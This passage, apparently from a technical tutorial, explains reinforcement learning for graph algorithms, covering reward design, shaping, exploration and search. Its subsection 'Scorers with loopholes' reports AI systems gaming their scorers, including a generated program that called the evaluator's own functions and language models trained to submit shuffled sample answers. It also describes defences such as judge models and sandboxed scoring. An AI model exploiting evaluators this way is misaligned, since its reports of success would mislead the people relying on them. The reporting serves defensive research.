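The imitation loss changes each score by the expert's probability minus the policy's, which is 1 − 1/3 = +0.667 for b and −0.333 for the other two. With the same step size as before, one update raises b's probability from 33% to 58%, compared with 39% for the policy gradient.

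The gap is much wider when the policy starts out badly. If it picks b only 1% of the time and splits the rest between a and c, the imitation update raises b's score by 0.99. The policy gradient update raises it by only about 0.007, because it multiplies the advantage by the probability of 0.01. A policy that rarely tries b rarely gets evidence about b from rewards, whereas the expert's label doesn't depend on what the policy tries.

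But copying an expert requires one that knows b is the right answer. That is easy to see on this path, and an exact solver can find the answer for the 16-node graphs in GNARL's training set. In this example, a bad expert is worse than none. An expert that always takes the lightest node would pick a or c, then the other one, for a total weight of 2. A network that copied it perfectly would never pick b, however long it trained.

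### Tree search as a home-made expert

A third approach uses the reward to create an expert for the network to copy. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi this way by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from the current position to find better ones, and the network then trains to imitate the search.

Abe, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Solving NP-Hard Problems on Graphs with Extended AlphaGo Zero*, adapted the method to graphs under the name CombOpt Zero. From the current state, the search simulates sequences of picks. At each state it follows the action with the highest value of

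Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, a′)) / (1 + N(s, a))

In this formula, Q is the average result of the action so far in the search, P is the network's probability for it, N counts how often the search has tried it, the sum runs over all actions a′ in that state, and c is a constant. The second term is large for actions that have a high probability from the network and that the search has seldom tried. When the simulation reaches a new state, the network estimates its value, and the search uses that estimate to update the averages of the actions that led there.

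After several simulations per available action, the search counts how many started with each action and turns the counts into probabilities. Suppose eight of 12 simulations on the path start with b, two with a and two with c. The training target for b is 8/12, or 67%. The network trains to match these targets and to predict the results of the finished runs. The improved network gives the next search better suggestions to start from.

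A Go game ends in a win or a loss, but a cover can have any weight, and large totals would outweigh the second term of the formula. CombOpt Zero therefore takes each result, subtracts the mean result of random play from the same state, and divides by the standard deviation. On the path, random play gives −1.5, −2 and −2.5 equally often, so the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 0.41. Picking b then scores (−1.5 + 2) / 0.41, or about 1.2, and picking a followed by the best second pick scores 0.

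Tree search needs a way to try out picks without committing to them, which a hand-written transition function provides. It also needs a lot of computing. Abe and colleagues trained CombOpt Zero with 32 processes and four GPUs, while S2V-DQN used one process and one GPU. With the same type of network, CombOpt Zero did better on most kinds of graph it had not trained on, but S2V-DQN did better on random graphs like those in training. Because the hardware was unequal, it is hard to attribute all of CombOpt Zero's advantage to the search. DeepMind's AlphaTensor and AlphaDev, which look for new algorithms for matrix multiplication and sorting, are built on the same loop.

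### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Recorded picks and rewards, old or new | Scoring a solution is slow |
| Policy gradients, PPO | New runs after every few updates | Scoring is cheap, or the probabilities themselves are useful |
| Tree search | An exact simulator and a lot of computing | The rules are known and quality matters most |
| Imitation | An expert's choices | A good expert exists and can handle the training graphs |

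The first three rows largely follow the advice in Darvariu and colleagues' 2024 survey. If the objective function takes a lot of computation to evaluate, they recommend an off-policy method such as Q-learning, because it learns from fewer runs. If the transitions and rewards are known exactly, they recommend methods that plan with them, such as tree search. These have done much better than methods that ignore this knowledge wherever researchers have compared the two on graph problems. Policy gradients make sense when the best policy is random. For example, a computer that forwards network traffic may do best to spread it among its neighbours.

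These recommendations can conflict. When a problem has simple transitions but a slow objective, a search that keeps scoring finished solutions has to repeat the slow computation each time. CombOpt Zero scores finished solutions whenever it plays at random to get its mean and standard deviation. The survey names no overall winner and notes that the field lacks systematic comparisons, so the advice rests partly on experience from games. Schulman and colleagues considered Q-learning with neural networks unreliable and poorly understood. Their main evidence was its lack of results on continuous control, which matters less for picking nodes from a list.

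Convenience also affects the choice of method. The survey by Darvariu and colleagues suggests starting with a method that doesn't plan, because free, tested implementations are easier to find. GNARL uses PPO from a standard open-source library for every problem that it trains by reward. One of these problems is adding edges to a network so that it stays connected when nodes fail. The transitions in this problem are known exactly and the objective takes a lot of computation to calculate. Both are reasons to choose another method under the survey's advice, although Darvariu is also an author of the GNARL paper.

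## Designing the reward

Q-learning, policy gradients and tree search all push the policy towards whatever earns the most reward, so the choice of reward determines what the policy learns. Choosing a reward is fairly easy when the quality of a solution is already a number, such as the weight of a vertex cover, but much harder when an answer is simply right or wrong.

### Rewarding every change in the score

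GNARL's standard reward is the change in the objective function J after each pick:

reward = J(s′) − J(s)

GNARL always maximises J, so for vertex cover J is minus the total weight of the nodes picked so far. On the path a–b–c from the last section, picking a and then c lowers J from 0 to −1 and then to −2.

If a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, its rewards add up to

[J(s₁) − J(s₀)] + [J(s₂) − J(s₁)] + … + [J(sₙ) − J(sₙ₋₁)] = J(sₙ) − J(s₀)

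When the rewards are added up, every score between the first and last cancels because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting score J(s₀) is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest total reward also has the best final score. The network gets a reward after every pick instead of only at the end.

With a discount γ below 1, the scores in between no longer cancel. On the path with γ = 0.4, picking a and then c earns −1 − 0.4 = −1.4, while picking b earns −1.5, so training would favour the heavier cover. GNARL avoids this by setting γ = 1, which is safe because every run has a maximum length.

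### The shaping theorem

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide training. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. An extra reward for moving from s to s′ is safe if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi), the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. They also proved a converse. An extra reward of any other form can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

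The terms cancel much as they do for J. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out the sum for a run that stops after n steps:

total with shaping = total without shaping + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The policy can't affect Φ(s₀), but it does affect which state a run ends in, so the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change which policy is best. In Grześ's example, one final state has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With γ = 1, shaping makes the state with no reward score higher, by 1,000 to 110. Setting the potential to zero in the state where a run stops prevents this, and the same applies when a run stops only because of a time limit.

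GNARL's reward is a case of this theorem. Suppose the only reward is J(sₙ), at the end of the run, and the potential is J in every state except the final one, where it is zero. Every earlier pick then earns J(s′) − J(s), and the last pick earns J(sₙ) + 0 − J(sₙ₋₁), so each pick earns the same step reward as before.

Taking a difference penalizes the policy for losing progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received rewards for getting closer to a goal and learned to ride in circles. Riding away carried no penalty, so the cyclist could be rewarded for the same progress repeatedly. Under the theorem, looping can't raise the total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that individual steps around a loop may still have positive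 rewards, and that only their discounted sum is the same for every policy.

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly training finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. Using J as the potential helps most when the score of a half-finished solution is a good predictor of the finished solution's score. It is a poor predictor on the path a–b–c, because the best first pick has the worst immediate reward.

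### Four rewards for a right-or-wrong answer

The tasks in CLRS-30 come with correct outputs but no objective function, so Schutz and colleagues had to define objectives to train on them with rewards. In the definitions below, f(v) is the length of the path from v back to the source through the current parents, and f*(v) is the true shortest distance.

| Reward | Definition |
|---|---|
| Match | Change in the share of nodes with f(v) = f*(v) |
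| Gap (Bellman-Ford only) | Change in the average of f*(v) − f(v) |
| Terminal | +1 for a correct solution |
| Per-step | −1 for every pick until the run ends |

The ten-pick run on nodes S, A, B and C from the section on decisions shows how these rewards differ. Each relaxation takes two picks. Calculating the gap reward requires a length for nodes that the run hasn't reached, here 20, the number of nodes times the heaviest edge.

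| Relaxation | Match | Gap | Terminal | Per-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A (A = 4, wrong) | 0 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| S to B (B = 1, right) | 0.25 | 4.75 | 0 | −2 |
| B to C (C = 6, wrong) | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | −2 |
| B to A (A = 3, right) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |
| A to C (C = 4, right) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | −2 |
| Total | 0.75 | 13 | 1 | −10 |

The faster run, which makes only the three useful relaxations, gets the same totals except in the last column, where it earns −6, so only the per-step reward favours short runs. The gap reward is also weak because most of it comes from reaching a node at all. After three relaxations, the slower run has collected 12.25 of the 13 points, although A and C are still wrong.

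Schutz and colleagues trained PPO policies on these rewards with five seeds and ten million picks each. On breadth-first search, the match reward led to a perfect success rate, but the result depended much more on the training settings than imitation did. With the terminal reward, the policy from one seed solved every test graph and the other four solved none. The terminal reward is zero until a run happens to get a whole graph right, so learning from it is a problem of exploration. The same kind of network learned breadth-first search by imitation in fewer than 100 training steps.

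Results were worse on Bellman-Ford, where no seed got more than 40% of the validation graphs right under any reward, though the match reward had the best average. Imitation reached 93.6% on 64-node test graphs.

Schutz and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difficulty of defining a suitable reward when a problem has no objective function. This can't be the whole explanation, because the match reward is very informative. Whenever some nodes have wrong distances, the one with the smallest true distance has a predecessor on its shortest path that is closer to the source, so it is already correct. Relaxing the edge between them immediately earns a positive reward. A policy given the reward of each possible relaxation in advance would therefore solve every graph. Without that information, the policy has to learn from the edge weights which relaxation will earn a reward. In breadth-first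 search, any edge from the layer just finished to an unreached node is a good choice. In Bellman-Ford, the policy has to compare sums of weights, and most relaxations early in training earn nothing or undo a correct distance. That difference probably matters more than how the reward is defined.

### The reference solution comes back

Calculating the match reward requires f*(v), so a program has to run a shortest-path algorithm on every training graph first. This is acceptable when testing the method on a solved problem, but the success on breadth-first search is therefore no evidence that the method would work where the answer is unknown.

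The gap reward is defined with f*(v) too, but f* cancels when GNARL takes the change from one state to the next:

[f*(v) − f_new(v)] − [f*(v) − f_old(v)] = f_old(v) − f_new(v)

So the reward is just the amount by which the paths got shorter, and a program can compute it without knowing the answer.

GNARL's Bellman-Ford environment still relies on a reference for early stopping and for the maximum run length, which comes from the expert's run. The per-step reward is useful only because runs can end early. Otherwise, every policy would get the same total. In GNARL's breadth-first search, all runs have the same length, so a policy can't learn anything from a per-step reward.

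The maximum length affects how much compute is needed. For cases without an expert, Schutz and colleagues suggest a limit of 2(|V| − 1)|E| picks, where |V| is the number of nodes and |E| the number of edges. For a graph with 64 nodes and 1,000 edges, that is 126,000 picks. GNARL's own limit is twice the length of the expert's run, which averages about 900 picks.

They also sketch an objective for Bellman-Ford that needs no reference: the total length of all the paths, with each path counting for at most |V|. GNARL maximises its objectives, so it would use the negative of this total. A path has at most |V| − 1 edges, so if the edge weights are at most 1, its length is always less than |V|. A node that the run hasn't reached, or whose parents form a loop, therefore always scores worse than a node with a proper path. The total is lowest exactly when every path is a shortest path. So shortest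 paths is, after all, one of the problems whose reward is easy to define.

### Checks that need no solver

The same approach works for several other problems with a single standard of correctness. Each has a test that is simpler or takes less computation than solving the problem, and a graded score that is best when a solution passes the test.

| Problem | The answer is right if | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
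| Shortest paths | No edge is tense | Total path length |
| Lightest spanning tree | No unused edge is lighter than another edge in the loop it would close | Total weight of the tree |
| Depth-first search (undirected graph) | No unused edge joins two separate branches of the tree | Number of edges that do |
| Sorting | No element is larger than the next one | Number of pairs in the wrong order |

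On the five-node graph from the first section, a depth-first search from A might visit B, D and C in turn, then return to D and visit E. The only unused edge, A–C, joins C to its ancestor, so the tree passes. The breadth-first tree, in which A is the parent of both B and C, fails because the unused edge C–D joins two branches.

Schutz and colleagues check depth-first search without a reference, using a recursive program that tests each subtree. But they trained the model for this task only by imitation, and they say no version of the match reward exists for depth-first search or Prim's algorithm. That is true for matching distances, but total tree weight would still work as an objective for Prim's algorithm if each unreached node added a penalty larger than any edge weight.

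In an NP-hard problem such as minimum-weight vertex cover, scoring a cover is easy, but nobody knows a fast general way to check that no lighter cover exists. Training by reward doesn't need that check, because it only compares covers with each other. However, the reward doesn't show how far the policy is from the best possible answer.

A graded score also helps in other kinds of search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs with a language model, to 67 mathematical problems. They found that it excels when the score is smooth enough to climb in small steps and sometimes struggles when it isn't. One of their examples is the search for a graph on 50 nodes with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-cycles. A standard local search counts the edges and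 subtracts a penalty for each forbidden shape, so a graph with one triangle still gets a useful score. But if the penalty for a triangle is smaller than the number of edges lost by removing it, the best-scoring graph keeps the triangle.

This way of finding algorithms doesn't apply where no such check exists. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) states that systems of this kind work only in the parts of science that have evaluators.

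### When scoring is too slow

Some objectives are easy to define but take a long time to compute. In robust graph construction, the edge-adding problem from the last section, the objective is the average fraction of nodes that have to fail before the network falls apart. For random failures in a 20-node graph, that is an average over about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders of failure, so in practice a program has to estimate it from a sample.

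By the shaping theorem, rewarding every added edge and giving a single reward at the end lead to the same best policy, so the designer can choose either. On 20-node graphs, GNARL adds ten edges per run and needs two picks for each, so ten million picks make 500,000 runs. Rewarding every edge means scoring about five million graphs, while a single final reward means scoring 500,000 finished graphs plus the starting graphs. The designer has to decide whether quicker feedback is worth the extra computing. Errors in the estimated scores cancel along the run, but only if the program reuses each estimate instead of sampling the same graph again for the next reward.

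Another option is to replace the objective with one that is faster to measure. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used language models to search for better algorithms on ten problems in computer systems, such as moving data between clouds and sharing work among processors. They mostly scored candidates in simulators, which can be orders of magnitude faster than a real system. Each search took between one and eight hours and cost at most $30. They say it is hard to build a fast, accurate simulator of something as complex as an operating system or a database. A high score in a simulator doesn't show that an algorithm will work well on the real system.

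A formula that is quick to compute can instead serve as the potential, while the slow objective still determines the final score. *PhysEDA* (2026) does this for a placement task in chip design, using a formula for how electrical influence fades with distance. The physics behind the simulator's reward includes the same decay, so the formula and the reward should agree most of the time. According to the paper, the shaping preserves the best policy, but the shaping term also depends on the final layout. This needs care because of Grześ's result: if the potential is not zero at the end, two finished layouts can receive different bonuses, and the formula then affects which of them ranks higher.

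Changing the objective can also change how hard the problem is. Darvariu and colleagues note that the complexity of a graph problem depends heavily on the reward, and that many researchers start work without first establishing that complexity.

### Correct and fast

An algorithm should be correct and fast, and a single reward has to measure both. The simplest way is to give 1 for a correct answer and subtract a small amount c for each pick. With c = 0.01, a policy that solves the four-node graph in six picks earns 0.94, and one that takes ten picks earns 0.90, so training favours the shorter run.

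The same penalty is too high for larger graphs. A 64-node graph needs at least 126 picks, so even a perfect run earns 1 − 1.26 = −0.26. If the policy could stop early, it would earn more by stopping immediately, for a reward of 0. GNARL has no stopping action, although Schutz and colleagues say that adding one would be easy. Dividing the penalty by the task size avoids the problem, but a designer who tested the reward only on small graphs might not notice that this was necessary.

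The alternative is to score only the speed of correct programs. ShinkaEvolve, one of the search programs that Cheng and colleagues tested, builds new candidates only from programs that work correctly. An almost correct program then gets no credit, as with a terminal reward. DeepMind's AlphaDev combines correctness and speed in its reward.

Some of the gains in Cheng and colleagues' study were only in speed. For one load-balancing problem, the search found a program that spread the work as evenly as an existing proprietary one and ran 13 times faster. Results like this are easier to trust than a gain in a score that mixes evenness and speed, because evenness stayed fixed while speed improved.

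### Rewards chosen by trial and error

Most people who design rewards try one, look at the result and adjust the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

They then watched 30 people with training in the field, most of them PhD students, design a reward for a small grid world. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with 10% probability at each step. The goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without being hungry. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry and thirsty.

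Fifty-three percent of participants submitted a reward whose best policy didn't do the task in every layout. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Each step spent only hungry earns 0.3, while walking to the food risks losing 1 for every step spent hungry and thirsty.

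Booth and colleagues traced such mistakes to how people think about rewards. In their study, 83% of participants talked about how good each state was, and only 30% considered how rewards would add up over time. A potential would have prevented this particular mistake, because the agent would lose as much reward by becoming thirsty again as it gained by quenching its thirst, so it would gain nothing by staying at the water.

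Almost all participants (97%) added guidance to the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain one, which gives 1 for each step without hunger. The guidance also tended to suit only one algorithm. The reward (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1), listed in the same order as before, scored 232,055 with a form of deep Q-learning but 107 with A2C, a policy gradient method. The rankings of 5,196 rewards at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. For both PPO and A2C, the plain reward was the best of the 107 tested.

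These results come from a single toy task, so the percentages may not carry over to graph problems. Still, they suggest caution about GNARL's comparison, because Schutz and colleagues tested the four rewards only with PPO, and another RL algorithm might rank them differently.

### Scorers with loopholes

Even a well-chosen objective has to be written as a program, and a search can exploit any mistake in that program. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems. In many of them, a system satisfied the reward as written without doing the task. Several documented cases from 2025 and 2026 come from searches for algorithms and mathematical constructions.

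In some cases, the scorer measured too little. Cheng and colleagues studied a load-balancing problem in which a model's many parts, called experts, have to be spread over several processors. One candidate gave zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues recommend more robust evaluators and limits on which parts of the code the search may edit.

Georgiev and colleagues describe a similar problem in mathematics, where a scorer was supposed to check that a function is positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points. For example, cos(2πx) would pass a test at the whole numbers, where it equals 1, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A scorer can avoid this error by also bounding how fast the function may fall between test points.

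A subtler loophole appeared in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in geometry. The goal was to find a function of a procedure's state that keeps falling as the procedure runs, which would help prove that the procedure always stops. Because the state included a running count of objects created, a function could keep falling just by subtracting that count, without capturing anything about the geometry. The first few AlphaEvolve runs exploited such signals. Redesigning the scoring to match the mathematical goal took more time than any other part of the project.

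Systems that write code have more room for exploits than a policy that can only pick nodes from a masked list. One AlphaEvolve user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of its length. The developers had added a second language model to review the set-up for common loopholes before each run. It caught many, but new ones still often appeared during the search.

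In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026), researchers had a language model write a scheduling program for cloud computing. One of its programs searched the running code for the scorer's functions and tried to use them to test candidates and keep the best. Genuine solutions reached about 0.01 and the exploits usually passed 0.015, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015. This crude filter would also discard a genuine solution that scored above the cutoff, and it misses any exploit that scores below it.

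Training by reinforcement learning can reinforce the same behaviour. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) trained language models to solve machine-learning tasks, and on hard tasks the reward soon stopped rising at a very low level. The models had learned to shuffle the sample answer file that comes with a task and submit it. The researchers added another model as a judge, which reads the code before it runs and gives a reward of −0.5 if it finds a trick. A trick then scores worse than an honest failure, but only if the judge recognises it.

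Exploits do more damage in an evolutionary search, where high-scoring programs become the parents of new ones. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single exploit with an inflated score can take over the population and make the rest of the search meaningless. Its system, Vesper, has an independent agent inspect each candidate that passes the scorer, and bars flagged candidates from becoming parents.

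*Evo-Bench* (2026) relies on separation instead. Its search may read the validation answers to diagnose failures, but the programs it produces run on copies of the tasks with the answers removed. The search cannot write to the scorers, and the final test begins only after the chosen program is frozen. This protects the scorers from tampering, but it doesn't help if they measure the wrong thing, as in the ranking-function case, where the search needed no access to the scoring code.

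## Finding good solutions by trial and error

A policy learns only from choices it has tried, so it may learn nothing even from a reward without loopholes. Exploration generates these tries, usually by picking some actions at random. It is harder when a run has to get more choices right before its reward differs from that of other runs.

### One rewarded sequence

Suppose a task takes H steps, offers k choices at each step, and rewards only one sequence of choices. An untrained policy that picks evenly gets the whole sequence right with probability

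(1/k) × (1/k) × … × (1/k) = k^(−H)

so it needs about k^H runs to succeed once. With ten choices per step, GNARL's budget of ten million picks buys the following:

| Steps | Possible sequences | Runs in ten million picks | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 2.5 million | 250 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1.7 million | 1.7 |
| 7 | 10 million | 1.4 million | 0.14 |
| 8 | 100 million | 1.25 million | 0.01 |
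| 10 | 10 billion | 1 million | 0.0001 |

Two extra steps turn a task that the policy will probably solve into one that it almost certainly won't.

Before the first success, training makes no progress. Every run returns 0, so the critic correctly predicts 0, every advantage is 0, and so is the policy gradient. After a success, progress can be fast. If a few updates raise the probability of each correct choice in the four-step task from 10% to 20%, success becomes 16 times as likely, so the policy has more successes to learn from. Luck early in training can therefore decide the outcome, which probably explains why GNARL's terminal reward for breadth-first search produced one perfect policy and four useless ones.

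### Why a 20-city tour is easier

The same arithmetic gives much worse odds for a round trip through 20 cities. With the starting city fixed, there are 19! orders for the rest, and each trip appears twice, once in each direction, which leaves about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours. Ten million picks make 500,000 tours, or about one in every 120 billion of those possible. If only the shortest tour earned a reward, the policy would almost certainly never earn one.

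Almost any two tours differ in length. The critic predicts an average length, and each run changes the weights because its tour is longer or shorter than predicted. GNARL also subtracts the length of each leg from the reward as the policy picks it. A long leg lowers the reward more than a short one on every graph and at every step, so 500,000 tours contain millions of examples of this pattern. The policy can then plan decent tours that look nothing like the ones it tried.

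Trial and error can find good solutions even with little training. In one experiment, Schutz and colleagues trained policies with only a million picks, a tenth of the usual number, on graphs of at most 20 cities. The policies then planned tours of 40 cities that were 5.0% longer than the best possible.

### Copying and adding

Researchers tried using reward to teach networks algorithms well before they applied the method to graphs in this form. *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2015) trained a network to copy, reverse and add strings of digits. The network reads one symbol at a time through a head that it moves left, right, up or down, and it decides when to write. Each correct output digit earns a reward of 1, and the run ends at the first mistake.

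The network learned only the head's movements from reward. Zaremba and colleagues trained its choice of digit directly on the correct answers, because these were available and gave a more reliable signal. They also used a curriculum, training on easy cases before hard ones. Inputs started at two or three digits and grew longer each time the network got everything right.

They trained each version ten times and counted a run as a success if it solved 50 test problems of 100 digits without error:

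| Task | Plain Q-learning | Improved Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 90% | 100% |
| Adding two numbers | 70% | 100% |
| Multiplying by one digit | 0% | 100% |
| Adding three numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Adding three numbers, with extra curriculum | 80% | 80% |

The improvements included scaling the predicted rewards by the number of digits still to write, which requires knowing how long the answer is. The improvements made no difference when the task was adding three numbers. There, the network has to move between three digits and read each one before it can write one correct digit, so early rewards are rarer. It learned this task only after Zaremba and colleagues started it on sums with many zeros and nothing to carry.

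Frequent rewards can be a problem too. In base 2, a network that reads the wrong digits still writes the right one about half the time, so wrong movements often earn a reward. Training a network to add two numbers took 250 minutes in base 2, which appears to be the time limit, compared with 21 minutes in base 10.

The networks sometimes learned the wrong procedure. To reverse a string, the head should move right until it finds an end marker, then move left while copying. Networks with memory tended to learn to turn round after about as many steps as the training strings needed, which fails on longer strings. This happened even when Zaremba and colleagues supplied the correct movements, so exploration was not the cause. A network without memory, which can't count steps, learned to reverse strings of 1,000 digits.

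### Sorting

Li, Gimeno and colleagues at DeepMind trained networks to sort lists in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* (2020). Each network controls four pointers into a list, and its only input is how the items at and next to those pointers compare. In the basic version, it can swap an item with its neighbour, move a pointer by one place, or set one pointer equal to another. These instructions are enough for bubble sort and insertion sort. An extended version adds swaps between the items at any two pointers and functions that can call themselves, which are enough for quicksort. Every step carries a small penalty, so sorting in fewer steps earns a higher total reward.

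Training from reward alone worked, in the sense that the networks sorted every test list correctly, even lists of 1,000 items. It also needed reward shaping, in the form of an extra reward for each swap that made the list more orderly. The average number of steps for 1,000 items was less impressive:

| Instructions | Textbook algorithm | Reward alone | Reward and a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 501,052 (insertion sort) | 748,785 | 500,057 |
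| Extended | 27,634 (quicksort) | 502,036 | 25,635 |

Even with quicksort's instructions available, the network trained by reward alone settled on a method that took about as many steps as insertion sort. Quicksort splits a list around one item and then calls itself on each part, and a half-built version sorts nothing. A policy that already sorts slowly would have to change many choices at once to reach quicksort, and almost every partial change lowers its reward. This is the single-sequence problem again, except that the policy starts from a mediocre solution instead of from nothing. Li and colleagues noticed that reward shaping made this problem worse, because the networks learned to sort sooner but got stuck with inefficient methods more easily.

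On lists of 20 items, the policy trained by reward alone took 221 steps, fewer than quicksort's 242. Li and colleagues therefore trained on lists of 30 to 50 items, where quicksort has the advantage, but training by reward alone still didn't produce it.

The results in the last column of the table come from adding a small imitation term to the reward training. At every step of the network's own run, the training program looks up what the textbook algorithm would do and nudges the policy towards it. The weight on this term was only 0.001, so the policy could still deviate from the textbook algorithm. Li and colleagues call the results new algorithms. Their evidence is that the network took 7% fewer steps than their own quicksort, together with videos of the runs, rather than a procedure that somebody could write down. The network also needs more computing per step than an ordinary program.

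### AlgoPilot

*AlgoPilot* (Yin, 2025) aimed to find a procedure that people could read. A network sorted lists by comparing two positions at a time and choosing whether to swap the pair it had just compared. It earned 1 for each swap that moved a smaller item forward and 0.5 for finishing, and lost 0.3 for each operation. It learned to sort nearly all lists of 6 to 10 items and about 95% of lists of 12 and 14, but it didn't learn to sort lists of 16. Its operations followed no visible pattern, which isn't surprising, since the reward didn't favour one.

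Yin then generated 1.5 million random programs, each with one loop inside another, a comparison and a swap, and trained a language model to predict their sequences of operations. Most of these programs can't sort. For each operation, the network received an extra reward of 0.02 × ln p, where p is the probability the language model gave that operation. This reward is −0.014 for an operation with a probability of 0.5 and −0.14 for one with a probability of 0.001. With this guidance, the network sorted about 95% of lists of eight items, using a pattern close to bubble sort with a few comparisons missing. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, turned each of ten recorded runs into a correct bubble sort program.

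The paper's subtitle says that no human-written programs were involved, which is true only in a narrow sense. A person wrote the template for the random programs, and its options include the right pair of loops for bubble sort, a comparison of each item with the next, and a swap when they are out of order. If the generator picks each option with equal probability, about one random program in a hundred is bubble sort. The extra reward steered the policy towards a family of programs that already contained bubble sort. Yin acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini probably knew bubble sort, but argues that anyone with basic programming experience could see the algorithm in the sequence.

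### A search with almost no middle ground

Some mathematical puzzles come close to the worst case in the first table. One comes from the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, open since 1965. A position is a pair of words made of the letters x and y and their inverses, x⁻¹ and y⁻¹, and a letter next to its inverse cancels. A move inverts a word, appends one word to the other, or adds a letter to one end of a word and that letter's inverse to the other end. The goal is the pair (x, y). Reaching it from (xy, y) takes three moves: inverting the second word, appending it to the first to get xyy⁻¹ = x, and inverting the second word back. The conjecture is that the goal can be reached from every pair that defines the trivial group, the group with only one element.

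In *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024) count 12 moves per position, so there are 12²⁰, or about 4 × 10²¹, sequences of 20 moves. Known solutions can take hundreds of moves, and other mathematicians have proved that for some families of pairs the number of moves needed grows faster than exponentially with the length of the words.

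The natural score, the total length of the two words, is misleading because a solution may have to make the words longer before it can make them shorter. Shehper and colleagues gave a reward of 1,000 for reaching the goal and otherwise minus the total length, with a floor of −10, which made training more stable. With this floor, any move that leaves the total length at 10 or more earns −10 whether it helped or not, so for long words the reward is as uninformative as one given only at the end.

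They trained PPO policies on 1,190 positions from a well-known family of possible counterexamples. Allowing longer runs made the results worse:

| Maximum moves per run | Positions solved |
|---|---|
| 200 | 431 |
| 400 | 402 |
| 2,000 | 219 |

A policy that has to stop after 200 moves cannot solve a position that needs 300. But a longer limit means fewer runs for the same amount of computation, a larger space to explore, and more moves to divide the credit for a success among. The policy trained with the 2,000-move limit was still improving when training ended, so the last row may understate what it could do.

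*The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini et al., 2026) examined how the difficulty of these positions is distributed. It used a greedy search, which keeps a list of every position it has reached and always continues from the shortest. An improved version of this search solved 604 of the 1,190 problems after examining 10,000 positions per problem, 640 after 1 million, and no more after 10 million. The other 550 stayed unsolved. Very few problems lay between easy and apparently impossible, so a policy that has mastered the easy ones has almost nothing slightly harder to practise on.

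### Curricula and what they assume

A curriculum works when someone can produce problems of intermediate difficulty. This is easy for sums, because a two-digit sum uses the same procedure as a 100-digit one. For a Rubik's cube, researchers scramble a solved cube by a few turns, then by more. Fagan and colleagues report that scrambling fails here. Scrambled versions of (x, y) are so easy that they can be solved just by shortening the words, and scrambled versions of a hard position lead back to the same hard position.

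Shehper and colleagues tried a different curriculum, lengthening the runs instead of the problems. They started with a limit of 200 moves and raised it in stages to 1,200 over 100 million moves of training. The best policy solved two positions that greedy search had missed at that point. The gain was small, but policies trained with a fixed limit had solved none.

Fagan and colleagues created intermediate cases by taking positions with known solutions and replacing letters throughout, for example writing xy for every x. The old solution still works after the same replacement, with a few more moves at the end, but the words have to get longer along the way, so greedy search fails. They trained a second network to choose the replacements that made the search hardest, and produced 1.1 million hard positions that are known to have solutions.

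Adding the generated positions to training raised the average number of benchmark positions solved from 588 to 605. A simpler dataset, made by listing short positions and keeping those that greedy search could solve, raised it to 607. The two-position difference is within the variation between seeds, so the generator has not yet shown an advantage over the simpler method. Both datasets also depend on a classical solver, since the generator started from positions that greedy search had solved.

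### Symmetry, larger moves and search

Two positions can look different and be the same problem. In this puzzle, the moves can rotate a word by moving a letter from the front to the back, so a pair of ten-letter words has up to 100 equivalent forms. Fagan and colleagues built a network that treats each word as a ring, so whatever it learns about one form applies to the others. It solved 588 positions on average, compared with 563 for a network that received each word in a standard rotation. GNARL's fixed starting city similarly removes duplicates, since every round trip of 20 cities would otherwise appear 20 times.

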